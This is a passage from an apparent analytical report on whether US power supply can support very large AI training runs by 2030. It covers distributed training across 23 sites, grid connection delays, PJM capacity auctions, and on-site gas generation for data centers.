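| Share of that company's capacity in one run | 80% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Power for the run | 8 GW | 1.5 GW | 6.6 GW | 22 GW |
| Energy if drawn all year | 70 TWh | 13 TWh | 58 TWh | 196 TWh |
| Compared with the 2030 reference case | 11% | 2% | 9% | 30% |

The low and high capacities come from Epoch AI and EPRI's 2025 paper. For the largest company's share, 15% is the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's current share of the world's computing, 25% is slightly more than OpenAI could have had of the US total, and 40% comes from the illustration of rapid growth. The shares for one run roughly match OpenAI's pattern, MiniMax's pattern and Epoch AI's original assumption.

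The central result is close to the old 8 GW only because two large changes offset each other. AI capacity is more than twice as high, but the share used by one run falls from 26% to 10%. At 26%, the run would get 17 GW.

A company also chooses how much of its computing capacity to put into one run. If it expected a large enough gain from a bigger model, it could stop most of its experiments for three months, though it would lose revenue if it also took chips away from customers. The high case is therefore hard to rule out, but it would require an unusually dominant company to commit an unusually large share of its capacity to one run.

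Extrapolating the trend gives 9 GW for the start of 2030, which is within this range. The largest company in the central case would have 16.5 GW and would have to use 55% of it for the run. OpenAI's plans are compatible with that. It expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and 40% of 12 GW would already be 4.8 GW. Anthropic seems to have less room. Its agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 GW, as much as the single run it forecast for 2028, but that capacity is for both training and serving its models.

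A 100 GW training run would need more than the country's total AI capacity in any column. If one run could use 26% of national AI capacity, the country would need about 380 GW of AI capacity to support a 100 GW run.

### Splitting a run across 23 sites

The central estimate of 6.6 GW is more than twice the planned size of Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site due in 2028. A developer could have that much power spread across several sites.

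Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, examines a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites. Each site would be in the eastern half of the country, next to an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity. A 4,800 km fiber-optic ring would connect the sites.

The 23 plants have 10.03 GW of spare capacity in total, just enough for the run. Epoch AI calculated this from each plant's average output over a year, but the local grid may need the whole plant on the hottest afternoons. Epoch AI thinks these particular plants are unlikely to be able to supply that much, and uses them as a rough guide to where power might be available.

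The cluster would have about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. In 100 days it could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the amount used to train Grok 4. The example model has 72 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The method for splitting the work is called data parallelism:

1. Every site holds a complete copy of the model.
2. The sites divide up a batch of training data, and the larger sites take more of it.
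3. Each site calculates a gradient from its part of the batch. The gradient is a list of how much to change each parameter, and in which direction, to improve the model.
4. The sites combine their gradients and make the same changes to their copies. All the copies are then identical again, and the next batch can begin.

To combine the gradients, each site splits its own into 23 pieces. The pieces travel around the ring in both directions, and each site adds its numbers as they pass. The totals then continue around the ring until every site has all of them. Each link has to carry data about equal to the model's size.

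Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar strategy with a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centers 1,000 km apart.

### Why it adds at most 5% to training time

The delay depends on how often the sites exchange gradients, and larger batches mean fewer exchanges. Beyond a certain size, however, a larger batch does little to improve each update to the model, because the update's direction is already precise enough. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that this limit is about 1.1 billion tokens for the example run. At that size, 2,000 trillion tokens make about 1.8 million batches, so a 100-day run has about 4.8 seconds for each.

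Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, about 5% of that time. The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.15 million gigabits. A link of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second would carry it in 190 milliseconds. Light in fiber takes another 24 milliseconds to go around the ring, and the switches add less than one millisecond. The total is about 220 milliseconds per exchange, which adds roughly five days to the run.

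Five days is the worst case, since it assumes the chips are idle during every exchange. In practice, a site can start sending the gradient for the model's last layers while still calculating the rest.

The distance between data centers matters much less than the bandwidth. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop linking the major US data centers and found that the delay from distance would still allow a far larger run than developers could power. With a tenth of the bandwidth, each exchange would take about 1.9 seconds, and if the chips had to wait for it, the run would take about 40% longer.

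The estimate of the batch limit is the weakest part of the calculation. It is extrapolated from much smaller training runs, and the largest batches DeepSeek used for its V3 model had only 63 million tokens. If the limit were 500 million tokens instead of 1.1 billion, the sites would have to exchange gradients more than twice as often, and the delay would be more than 10% unless they had faster links or did more of the exchange while computing.

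### The $410 million network

Epoch AI estimates that burying fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and that the 120 fiber pairs needed to carry 6 petabits per second add $6,700 per kilometer. Over 4,800 kilometers, that comes to about $290 million. Each site also needs around 240 switches at a little over $20,000 each, or $120 million for all 23 sites.

The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total. Epoch AI left out amplifiers along the route, which it expects to cost less than $5 million.

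The estimate also has no separate entry for the optical transceivers that send and receive the signals. With 64 channels on each fiber pair, the ring would need about 350,000 of them. If each cost $10,000, they would add $3.5 billion, far more than the rest of the network but only 1.5% of the cost of the buildings and servers. The network therefore looks affordable even if $410 million is much too low.

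### Drawbacks of a distributed run

Each link between sites can fail, and a site that drops out holds up the other 22 unless the software can continue without it. At Meta's improved rate of one interruption per 54,000 chip-hours, a run on 3.7 million chips would be interrupted about every 53 seconds. A single campus with as many chips would have the same problem, but its engineers would not also have to coordinate recovery, scheduling and saved copies of the model across several states.

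The developer would also need permits from 23 sets of local authorities, skilled workers at every site, and permission to lay fiber across state lines. Spending more money would do little to speed this up. If one county refused a data center, the developer would have to find another plant and reroute the fiber ring.

Building a distributed cluster is also a bet that future training methods will work over long distances. Any method that does will also work on one campus, but some methods work only on one campus. Current trends favor distribution because developers use a growing share of their computing to generate synthetic data and to have models practice tasks, and this work is easier to divide among sites than the main training run. A new method that needed constant communication between chips would favor the large campus.

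For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and spread out only when they have to. Above 10 GW, it expects them to link sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

### What a single transmission line can carry

Limited transmission capacity is a strong reason to split a very large cluster across several sites. The highest-capacity US lines, with two circuits at 765 kilovolts, carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Without power plants nearby, a 10 GW campus would need at least two of these lines, and a 100 GW campus would need about 15. China, India and the European Union have high-capacity direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 GW.

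The sites in the 23-site design average about 435 MW, which is well within what one large line can deliver. Utilities may also prefer customers of this size because, if a developer went bankrupt, it would be much easier to find a new buyer for 400 MW than for 10 GW.

Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the total power it needs. A 100 GW cluster would need 230 sites of 435 MW each.

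### What companies have linked so far

Since Epoch AI published its design, equipment makers have started to sell products for linking distant data centers. Shilov reported in June that the chipmaker Marvell would have samples later in the year (*Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers*, 2026). By November, Google and Cisco were also working on networks between regions, according to Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026).

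*WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial system, already available, that links two data centers 83 km apart so customers can use them as one cluster. WEKA, which supplies part of the system and has an interest in presenting it well, gives its bandwidth as 136 terabits per second in *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). That is about 1/44 of what each link in Epoch AI's ring would need. At that speed, exchanging gradients for the 72-trillion-parameter model would take 8.5 seconds, longer than the 4.8 seconds of calculation between exchanges. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, it would take about a quarter of a second. The technology therefore suits today's models over short distances.

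Meta's Prometheus is much larger, but its buildings are all in the New Albany area. Microsoft has the most relevant plan for long distances, a network of large AI data centers that can train models across several regions. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta should have about 3.5 GW of facility power in 2028, including 2.7 GW in Wisconsin. If Microsoft trains one model on both, it will directly test whether a multi-gigawatt run can work without a multi-gigawatt campus.

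## How fast the US can add power plants and lines

Spreading a training run over many sites lets a developer use spare power in more places, but the country still has to generate the electricity. In Berkeley Lab's reference case, data centers use 457 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, which requires 52 GW of extra average supply by 2030. Their use grows by an average of 76 TWh a year, while electricity sales to all US customers grew by 83 TWh in 2025.

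Growth also speeds up in the reference case, where data centers would add about 87 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030. In EIA's November outlook, total US generation rises by 170 TWh over 2026 and 2027 combined, or 85 TWh a year. If all other electricity use grew by 1% a year, the country would need about 126 TWh more each year, including the data center growth, or 14 GW of average supply.

### What the new power plants will produce

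Developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned to add 86 GW in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Most of this capacity is solar panels and batteries, which supply far less energy than they would if they ran constantly at full capacity. The last two columns show estimates of the 2026 plants' average output and of how much of their capacity grid planners could count on when supply is tightest.

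| Type | Added in 2025 (GW) | Planned for 2026 (GW) | Average output of the 2026 plants (GW) | Dependable supply at peak (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27.2 | 43.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| Batteries | 15 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Wind | Under 6 | 11.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Gas and other | About 5 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Total | 53 | 86 | 16 | 27 |

The average outputs assume that solar farms produce 22% of their capacity, as existing large ones do, and wind farms 35%. The figure for gas plants is 40%, because almost half of the planned gas capacity is combustion turbines, which mostly run at peak times. The peak column uses PJM's ratings of 13% for solar, 34% for wind and 78% for gas, as reported in CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The 50% for batteries is an assumption. Batteries don't generate power, but they can store solar power at midday and release it for a few hours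 in the evening.

If developers build everything on the list, the 2026 plants will produce about 142 TWh a year, more than the 126 TWh the country needs to add. But in mid-2025 developers still expected to finish 64 GW that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar*, and they finished 83% of it. The same shortfall in 2026 would cut the new plants' annual output to about 118 TWh, less than the country needs.

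Some new plants only replace old ones. Electrek reports a forecast that fossil-fuel capacity will fall by 4.2 GW in 2026 despite the new gas plants, which means about 10 GW of older plants would close. Existing gas plants can make up part of the difference by running for more hours, so it seems possible to supply the yearly energy at this pace of construction.

Meeting peak demand is harder. According to the energy company GridBeyond, NERC expected 30.5 GW of new solar to supply 16.4 GW, or 54% of its capacity, at the summer peak. PJM's 13% rating for solar is much lower because it also accounts for winter mornings before sunrise. New solar therefore reduces the risk of shortfalls much faster in summer than in winter. FERC's *2026 Summer Energy Market and Electric Reliability Assessment* (2026) found that this risk was falling in summer and rising in the other three seasons.

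CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country and found that dependable capacity stayed flat or fell from 2010 to early 2025, because wind and solar farms replaced coal plants. Installed capacity grew by 172 GW over the same period. CSIS concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, and that each new gigawatt of data centers needs a matching gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

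### The gas boom of the 2000s

The United States has built dependable plants much faster before. According to CSIS, companies added more than 220 GW of capacity from 2001 to 2005, or 44 GW a year, during a boom in gas plants. The net increase from 2000 to 2010 was about 250 GW, or 25 GW a year.

At PJM's rating for gas, a 100 GW cluster would need about 128 GW of gas plants. Building that much would take five years at the decade's average rate, or three years at the 2001 to 2005 rate, if all new capacity went to the cluster.

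Current plans for gas are much smaller. In early 2025, EIA data showed nearly 30 GW of gas plants opening by 2030, and a broader S&P survey found more than 70 GW that could open by then. Even 70 GW over five years would average only 14 GW a year.

Nuclear power will add little by 2030. CSIS lists three closed reactors that could restart, totaling 2.2 GW, and estimates that upgrades at existing plants could add 3 GW or more.

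Keeping old coal plants open helps sooner. The US had 188 GW of coal plants at the end of 2024, and a year earlier forecasters had expected 70 to 100 GW to close by 2035. When a coal plant closes, the utility has to replace it before serving new customers, so each postponed closure leaves a new plant free to supply data centers. Utilities can't postpone closures for long, since 70% of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old.

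### Waiting to connect to the grid

The median new power plant waited less than 20 months for its grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Most of that time goes to studies:

1. The developer joins the interconnection queue, which is usually first come, first served.
2. The grid operator simulates peak demand with the new plant connected and estimates the cost of any upgrades needed to prevent overloads.
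3. The developer sees the cost and decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. The operator works out how to connect the plant physically and gives a second estimate.
5. If the developer accepts, they sign an agreement and the utility starts building the upgrades.

Grid connection agreements signed in 2023 took a median of 34 months from request to signature. Withdrawals cause much of the delay. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000, often because they had applied in several places or had no customer yet. When a project drops out, the grid upgrades it would have paid for may never be built, so the operator may have to restudy the projects behind it in the queue. After one restudy, upgrade costs for a 242 MW wind farm that was already running tripled to $99 million.

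Grid operators have responded by raising deposits and studying projects in groups, so that one withdrawal matters less. PJM's reopened queue drew 811 projects totaling 220 GW, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*. If 72% of that capacity dropped out too, about 62 GW would remain.

Texas connects power plants faster because it lets them connect before grid upgrades are finished, as long as they cut their output when lines are overloaded. Other regional grids offer the same option, but developers there choose the slower, firm connection for 87% of their capacity because they would otherwise lose payments for being available at peak times.

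Data centers wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. CSIS found waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia. In October 2025, data centers with 143.5 GW of demand were waiting in Texas, where the grid's record peak demand was 85.9 GW.

### Turbines, transformers, lines and pipelines

A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but CSIS found in early 2025 that turbine makers had orders stretching past 2028. If the average wait is still the five years that Bean reported, a turbine ordered today would arrive at the end of 2031. Most of the large gas plants that will run by 2030 must therefore already have turbines on order. An AI company can pay another buyer for an earlier place in line, but that does not increase the country's supply of turbines.

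Every power plant and large data center also needs transformers to convert electricity between the site's voltage and the grid's, and these are backordered for years as well.

Transmission lines are the most common cause of delay for power plants, according to a survey of developers cited by Works in Progress. A finished plant may still have to wait for a line to carry its power. Full lines already force operators to use expensive local plants while cheaper ones farther away sit idle, and such inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before. Relief seems likely to be slow. FERC found that new transmission was mostly for reliability and for replacing old equipment, and few planned infrastructure projects have been approved, according to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*.

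CSIS considers natural gas cheap and plentiful but notes that developers can build gas plants only where a pipeline has room. Cold weather strains pipelines further, because homes need more gas for heating at the same time as power plants need more fuel. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that pipeline and transmission limits could cause shortfalls during extreme weather in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England.

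### Three PJM auctions at the price cap

PJM pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year, and sets the price by auction. The price was low while the region had spare capacity and jumped as data centers used it up.

| Year of supply (from June) | Price per MW per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | Enough supply |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | At the price cap |
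| 2027/28 | $333.44 | At the cap, about 6.5 GW short |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | At the cap, 6.8 GW short |

The first two prices come from PJM (2024) and the others from OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*. Without the cap, the latest price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*.

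High prices have brought in very little new supply. PJM's July 2026 auction drew 525 MW of new plants and upgrades, down from 774 MW in the previous auction, Utility Dive reports. This is strong evidence that PJM cannot add much by 2028. It is weaker evidence about 2030 and later, because the auction took place less than two years before the supply was due, which is too little time to order a turbine and build a plant at any price.

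PJM (2026) expects to have 14.7% more supply than its forecast peak demand, below its target of 20%. The target is strict, allowing no more than one shortage in ten years, so missing it does not make blackouts certain. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator in which the worst case for 2030 has shortages on more than 13 days a year.

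PJM wants to fill the gap with a special purchase, offering contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of up to $555 per MW per day. It had planned to start in September 2026, but FERC suspended the plan for five months to settle some of its terms. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM now plans to start on March 1, 2027, after recalculating the shortage.

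Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need only 630 MW instead of 6,800 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If they are right, most of the shortage consisted of data centers that utilities no longer expect by 2028. Their estimate is the best recent evidence for the skeptics' claim that utilities count projects too early.

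Even the highest of these prices would hardly matter to an AI company. At $555 per MW per day, reserving 1 GW costs about $200 million a year, while the data center using it loses about $10 billion a year in value. The companies can afford new power plants but have trouble getting them in time.

### NERC's warning and its critics

Every year NERC compiles ten-year forecasts from utilities and grid operators across North America into a report. Expected growth in summer peak demand rose from 55 GW in the 2022 edition to 80 GW in 2023, 132 GW in 2024 and 224 GW in the latest. Data centers account for most of the latest summer increase. Winter peak demand is expected to grow even more, by 246 GW. The latest edition is dated January 29, 2026, and uses projections from mid-2025 (POWER Magazine, *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*).

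NERC's chief executive told Congress in March that 13 of the 23 areas NERC assessed may run short of electricity within ten years (Robb, 2026). The areas at high risk include PJM, Texas, the main Midwestern grid and parts of the Pacific Northwest.

Grid Strategies' *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026) argues that NERC overstates the danger by leaving out plants that will probably connect, giving too little credit for power from neighboring regions, and relying on demand forecasts that are too high. The last point is persuasive, because NERC's forecasts come from the utilities, and in an earlier comparison Grid Strategies found utilities' data-center forecasts about 40% too high.

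NERC's shorter-term reports have also become more positive. Utility Dive reports that summer capacity grew by 58 GW in a year, and that four areas faced a risk of shortfalls in extreme heat in 2026, down from six. In November, NERC said the winter outlook had improved, even though demand was rising in 21 of 23 regions (Skinner, in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*).

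Some of this improvement may come from data centers connecting late. NERC officials said such delays made demand harder to forecast. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) cites analysts who call the calmer summer a reprieve. New plants have kept up with the demand that has arrived so far, which is much smaller than the demand in the ten-year forecasts.

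### Federal rules for large users

In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers larger than 20 MW. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to improve their own rules or defend them. The law firm Linklaters explains that FERC's chairman preferred this approach largely because a national rule would take longer. The orders cover customers of about 50 MW or more, but do not apply to Texas or to utilities outside the six regions.

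On the same day, the Texas regulator approved a plan for the state's grid operator to study requests of 75 MW or more in batches instead of one at a time. The operator expects to accept applications for the next batch in summer 2027.

PJM's experience shows how hard it is to write such rules. It proposed to connect large users quickly if it could cut their power during shortages. Users that brought matching new generation would be exempt from these cuts. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

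On November 16, PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would be almost two years shorter than the 34-month median for power plants. Solar farms and batteries would benefit most, because gas plants would still have to wait for turbines even if they were approved quickly.

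### Whether the delays will ease before 2030

CSIS calls electricity the tightest limit on US computing. The strongest reason to think it will still limit computing in 2030 is that the decade has about three years left, less than the reported wait for a turbine or the median wait for a grid connection. Meta's Hyperion campus is already waiting for its gas plants.

The opposing view is that factories are small because orders were low for two decades, and that they will grow now that buyers are paying more. The growth of batteries supports this view, since developers installed more than 40 GW in five years, including a record 15 GW in 2025, and planned another 24 GW for 2026. The gas boom also supports it, because turbine factories and construction crews then delivered about seven times as much gas capacity a year as is planned for 2026.

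There is little sign yet that waits for turbines are getting shorter, and the roughly 100 GW that the three largest makers expected to sell over five years has to supply the whole world. Solar and batteries will probably provide most of the extra supply before 2030, with faster turbine production mattering mainly after that.

An estimate from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, makes it possible to calculate how much data-center growth this would allow. Sercy and Reed (2025), in *The arithmetic of availability*, took the projects in the interconnection queues, applied past completion rates, and counted only what each type of plant supplies at peak. They expect 118 GW of new peak supply by 2030:

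- 37 GW from gas and nuclear plants
- 26 GW from wind and solar farms
- 55 GW from batteries and hybrid plants, such as solar farms with batteries

That is about 24 GW a year, close to the 27 GW estimated above for the plants planned for 2026.

Sercy and Reed use forecasts that demand will grow by 33 to 109 GW from data centers and 51 GW from other customers. With a reserve of about 23%, the country would need 103 to 197 GW. Berkeley Lab's reference case implies about 58 GW of data-center growth at peak, which would put the need at 134 GW and leave the country 16 GW short.

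If data centers had to fit within the 118 GW, they could add about 45 GW at peak instead of 58 GW. They would then use about 560 TWh in 2030, between Berkeley Lab's low and reference cases.

The result depends heavily on how fast demand from other customers grows. If their peak demand grew by only 1% a year, data centers could add nearly 60 GW, enough for the reference case. But Sercy and Reed describe only additions, and closing 20 GW of coal plants would cancel that gain.

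On these numbers, a 10 GW cluster would take more than a fifth of the 45 GW, and a 100 GW cluster would need more than twice what the whole country could supply. Even 10 GW would be difficult to supply in one location. PJM, the largest grid, expects demand to grow by about 30 GW by 2030, so a 10 GW cluster there would account for about a third of the increase.

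## Whether data centers can get power without waiting for the grid

Based on the Niskanen Center's count of new plants, the grid could support about 45 GW of added data center demand at peak by 2030, 13 GW less than the 58 GW implied by Berkeley Lab's reference case. Developers can get around this shortfall by building power plants at their own sites or by becoming flexible loads, which means agreeing to cut their draw during the few hours a year when the grid is short of power.

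*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 essay by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), is that energy is cheap compared with computer hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. US generation stayed flat for decades, but so did demand, and inflation-adjusted electricity prices hardly changed. That makes the lack of growth poor evidence that the country can't build more power plants.

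According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*, the United States has enough energy but can't connect new plants and users fast enough. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concluded that the main technological barrier to 5 GW clusters was building new power capacity, and that the most practical place to build it was at the data center.

### What power costs next to chips

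In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated what an AI developer would pay if it had to fund its own gas plants:

1. An H100 chip cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts, or roughly $17,000 per kilowatt.
2. A gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 if it captured 95% of its carbon dioxide. Each chip therefore needed $1,500 to $4,000 of power plant.
3. Running a plant with carbon capture cost about 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI doubled this to allow for a generous premium, which gave about $2,000 of electricity per chip for a training run.
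4. The more expensive plant and its electricity came to $6,000, or 20% of the price of the chip.

Epoch AI expected the share to reach 40% by 2030. Computing per dollar was doubling every two years and computing per watt every three. At those rates, a dollar would buy eight times as much computing after six years, and that computing would draw twice as much power.

The 20% is too high in that it assumes carbon capture, which nobody had built at scale. Without it, the same method gives about 9%. The 20% is also too low in that $2,000 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour pays for only nine and a half months at full power, and owners keep their chips for years. At the 8.7 cents that data centers were paying, five years of electricity would have cost about $6,500 per chip, or 22% of its price.

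Prices have risen since then. S&P Global reported in June 2026 that on-site power cost $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, including spare equipment. That was 30% to 50% more than two years earlier and at least twice what large customers typically pay for grid power. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which can draw about 1.2 GW, costs $32 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If all its power cost $165 per megawatt-hour, the total would be up to $1.7 billion a year, or $8.5 billion over five years, which is 27% of the cost of the site.

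On-site power would cost at least twice as much as grid power, so at full draw the site would pay at least $850 million a year extra. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that an AI cloud earns $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, or $8 to $10 billion for a site with Abilene's 824 MW of IT power. With $6.4 billion a year subtracted for the site's declining value, opening three to six months earlier would earn back one year's extra $850 million. A grid connection can take years, so on-site power looks worth the price as long as demand for AI holds up.

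The 40% forecast for 2030 now looks too high. It requires spending on chips per gigawatt to fall by half, but Stargate's planned cost per gigawatt is no lower than Aschenbrenner's estimate for 2022.

Few people dispute that AI companies can afford the power. But PJM's auctions hit their price cap three times and still attracted few new plants, so getting power without waiting for the grid also depends on whether there is equipment to buy.

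### Small turbines, engines and fuel cells

Utilities usually buy very large gas turbines for combined-cycle plants. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey by the research firm Cleanview, found only one on-site project that planned to use such large turbines. The others avoid the long wait by using smaller machines. Pandey and colleagues give these figures for late 2025:

| Equipment | Output of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time | Cold start to full power |
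|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 5–10 minutes |
| Small industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | About 20 minutes |
| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | About 10 minutes |

At these lead times, a machine ordered in December 2026 would arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. Some developers get turbines sooner by renting truck-mounted ones or buying used ones. Others have ordered from companies new to the business, including Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet.

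Small turbines need more fuel than large combined-cycle plants. Pandey and colleagues estimate that the large plants are 50% to 80% more efficient than turbines that waste their exhaust heat. A developer who uses small turbines to avoid the queue for large ones therefore burns 50% to 80% more gas for the same electricity, which makes it harder to find a pipeline with enough spare capacity.

Fuel cells avoid that problem. They make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, and match the efficiency of a large gas plant. They emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, and crews can install them in weeks. But they cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, and their cells wear out after five or six years. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, was making 1 GW a year in mid-2026 and planned to double that by year-end. The largest fuel-cell plants running in late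 2025 produced only tens of megawatts, but Oracle now plans 2.45 GW of fuel cells for the Stargate site in New Mexico. They would still need gas, and the state has blocked the pipeline.

Solar panels don't need a gas pipeline, but a data center also needs power at night. Large US solar farms average 22% of their maximum output, so supplying a constant 1 GW takes about 4.5 GW of panels. Running the data center through a 14-hour winter night would also take 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries, about 20 times what Meta's gas-powered site in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have. It would still need gas or the grid during a run of cloudy days. Thomas found that developers often promise renewable or nuclear power for later but almost always build gas first.

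### Replacing the grid's reliability

The US grid delivers power 99.93% of the time because its thousands of plants can back each other up. An off-grid data center has to buy its own spare generators. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a site that needs 200 MW installs nine 30 MW turbines. Seven run, the eighth starts if one of them fails, and the ninth fills in during maintenance. The site therefore buys 270 MW of capacity, 35% more than it needs, which raises the cost from $1,700–2,000 to about $2,300–2,700 per kilowatt of demand.

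A site used only for training can manage with fewer spare generators, because the developer can restart an interrupted run from a saved copy of the model. An outage at a site that serves users cuts off customers. xAI in Memphis and OpenAI's partners in Abilene have used on-site gas turbines to start training before their grid connections are ready, after which the turbines become backup.

During training, the chips' power draw can rise or fall by megawatts in less than a second. Gas generators can't adjust that quickly, so many sites add batteries to absorb the changes.

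### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, now SpaceXAI, was the first to show how fast on-site power could be. In 2024 it opened the 140 MW first stage of its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis in 122 days. It rented 16 MW turbines and brought in truck-mounted engines, so it did not have to wait for new equipment or a full grid connection. By mid-2026 Thomas counted 1,498 MW of gas turbines at Colossus 1 and 2, about three-quarters of all the on-site capacity running at US data centers.

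The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply nearby after xAI installed them. When Tennessee did not issue permits fast enough for the second site, xAI put that site's power plant across the state line in Mississippi.

Few developers can count on moving that quickly. An air permit can take a year or more, even in Texas. In New Jersey, Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get one for a 400 MW gas plant, and seven of the nine deliveries of computing it owes Microsoft depend on that plant. But Ohio approves on-site plants in 45 days with no public hearing.

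Diesel generators, the usual backup at data centers, do not avoid these limits. Under the Clean Air Act, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a much more demanding permit. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could emit that much in a few hours.

### How much developers plan and how much is running

Thomas found 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power, with about 90 GW of generators in total. That is more than a quarter of all planned data-center capacity. An earlier edition, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, found 46 sites with 56 GW, or roughly 30%. Planned on-site capacity grew by 60% between the two editions, but its share fell because plans for other data centers grew faster.

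| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Power plant under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported similar worldwide figures in March, with 2 GW running and about 114 GW planned. But it put 7.5 GW under construction, far more than the 1.1 GW in Thomas's table, probably because the table counts only sites where work on the power plant itself has begun. Elsewhere in the survey, Thomas lists about 7.8 GW due in 2027 at data centers under construction, some of which have no generators yet.

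Many of the announced projects may never open. Fermi America describes its Texas campus of up to 17 GW as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* found no noticeable activity there for months because the company had no tenant and could not raise the money. Those that are built can work well. A Vantage data center in Virginia has run entirely on its own eight turbines since September 2025, after the utility said a connection would take many years.

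Thomas expects about 3 GW to be running at the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW a year later, depending on delays. S&P Global reports a projection that on-site power will meet about a quarter of new data-center demand by 2030. A quarter of the 58 GW in the reference case is 14.5 GW, slightly more than the 13 GW shortfall. Supplying 14.5 GW with 35% spare capacity would take about 20 GW of generators, less than a quarter of what developers have announced. On-site power could therefore close the national shortfall even if most of the announced projects fail.

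### The Duke study of flexible load

Cutting demand at peak times needs much less new equipment. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, estimated how much new demand existing grids could serve if the new users cut back when necessary. They covered 22 grid areas with 95% of US peak demand and calculated the room in each one:

1. They took the highest demand that planners were already prepared to serve in each season.
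2. They added a constant new load to demand in every hour of the year.
3. Whenever the total went above the seasonal peak, the new load had to cut its draw by the excess.
4. They added up the cuts and divided them by the energy the new load would have used at full power all year.
5. They increased the new load until this share reached a chosen limit.

On a hypothetical grid with a planned peak of 100 GW, a new 5 GW load can run at full power whenever other demand is below 95 GW. If other demand reaches 97 GW, the new load must cut its draw by 2 GW, or 40%.

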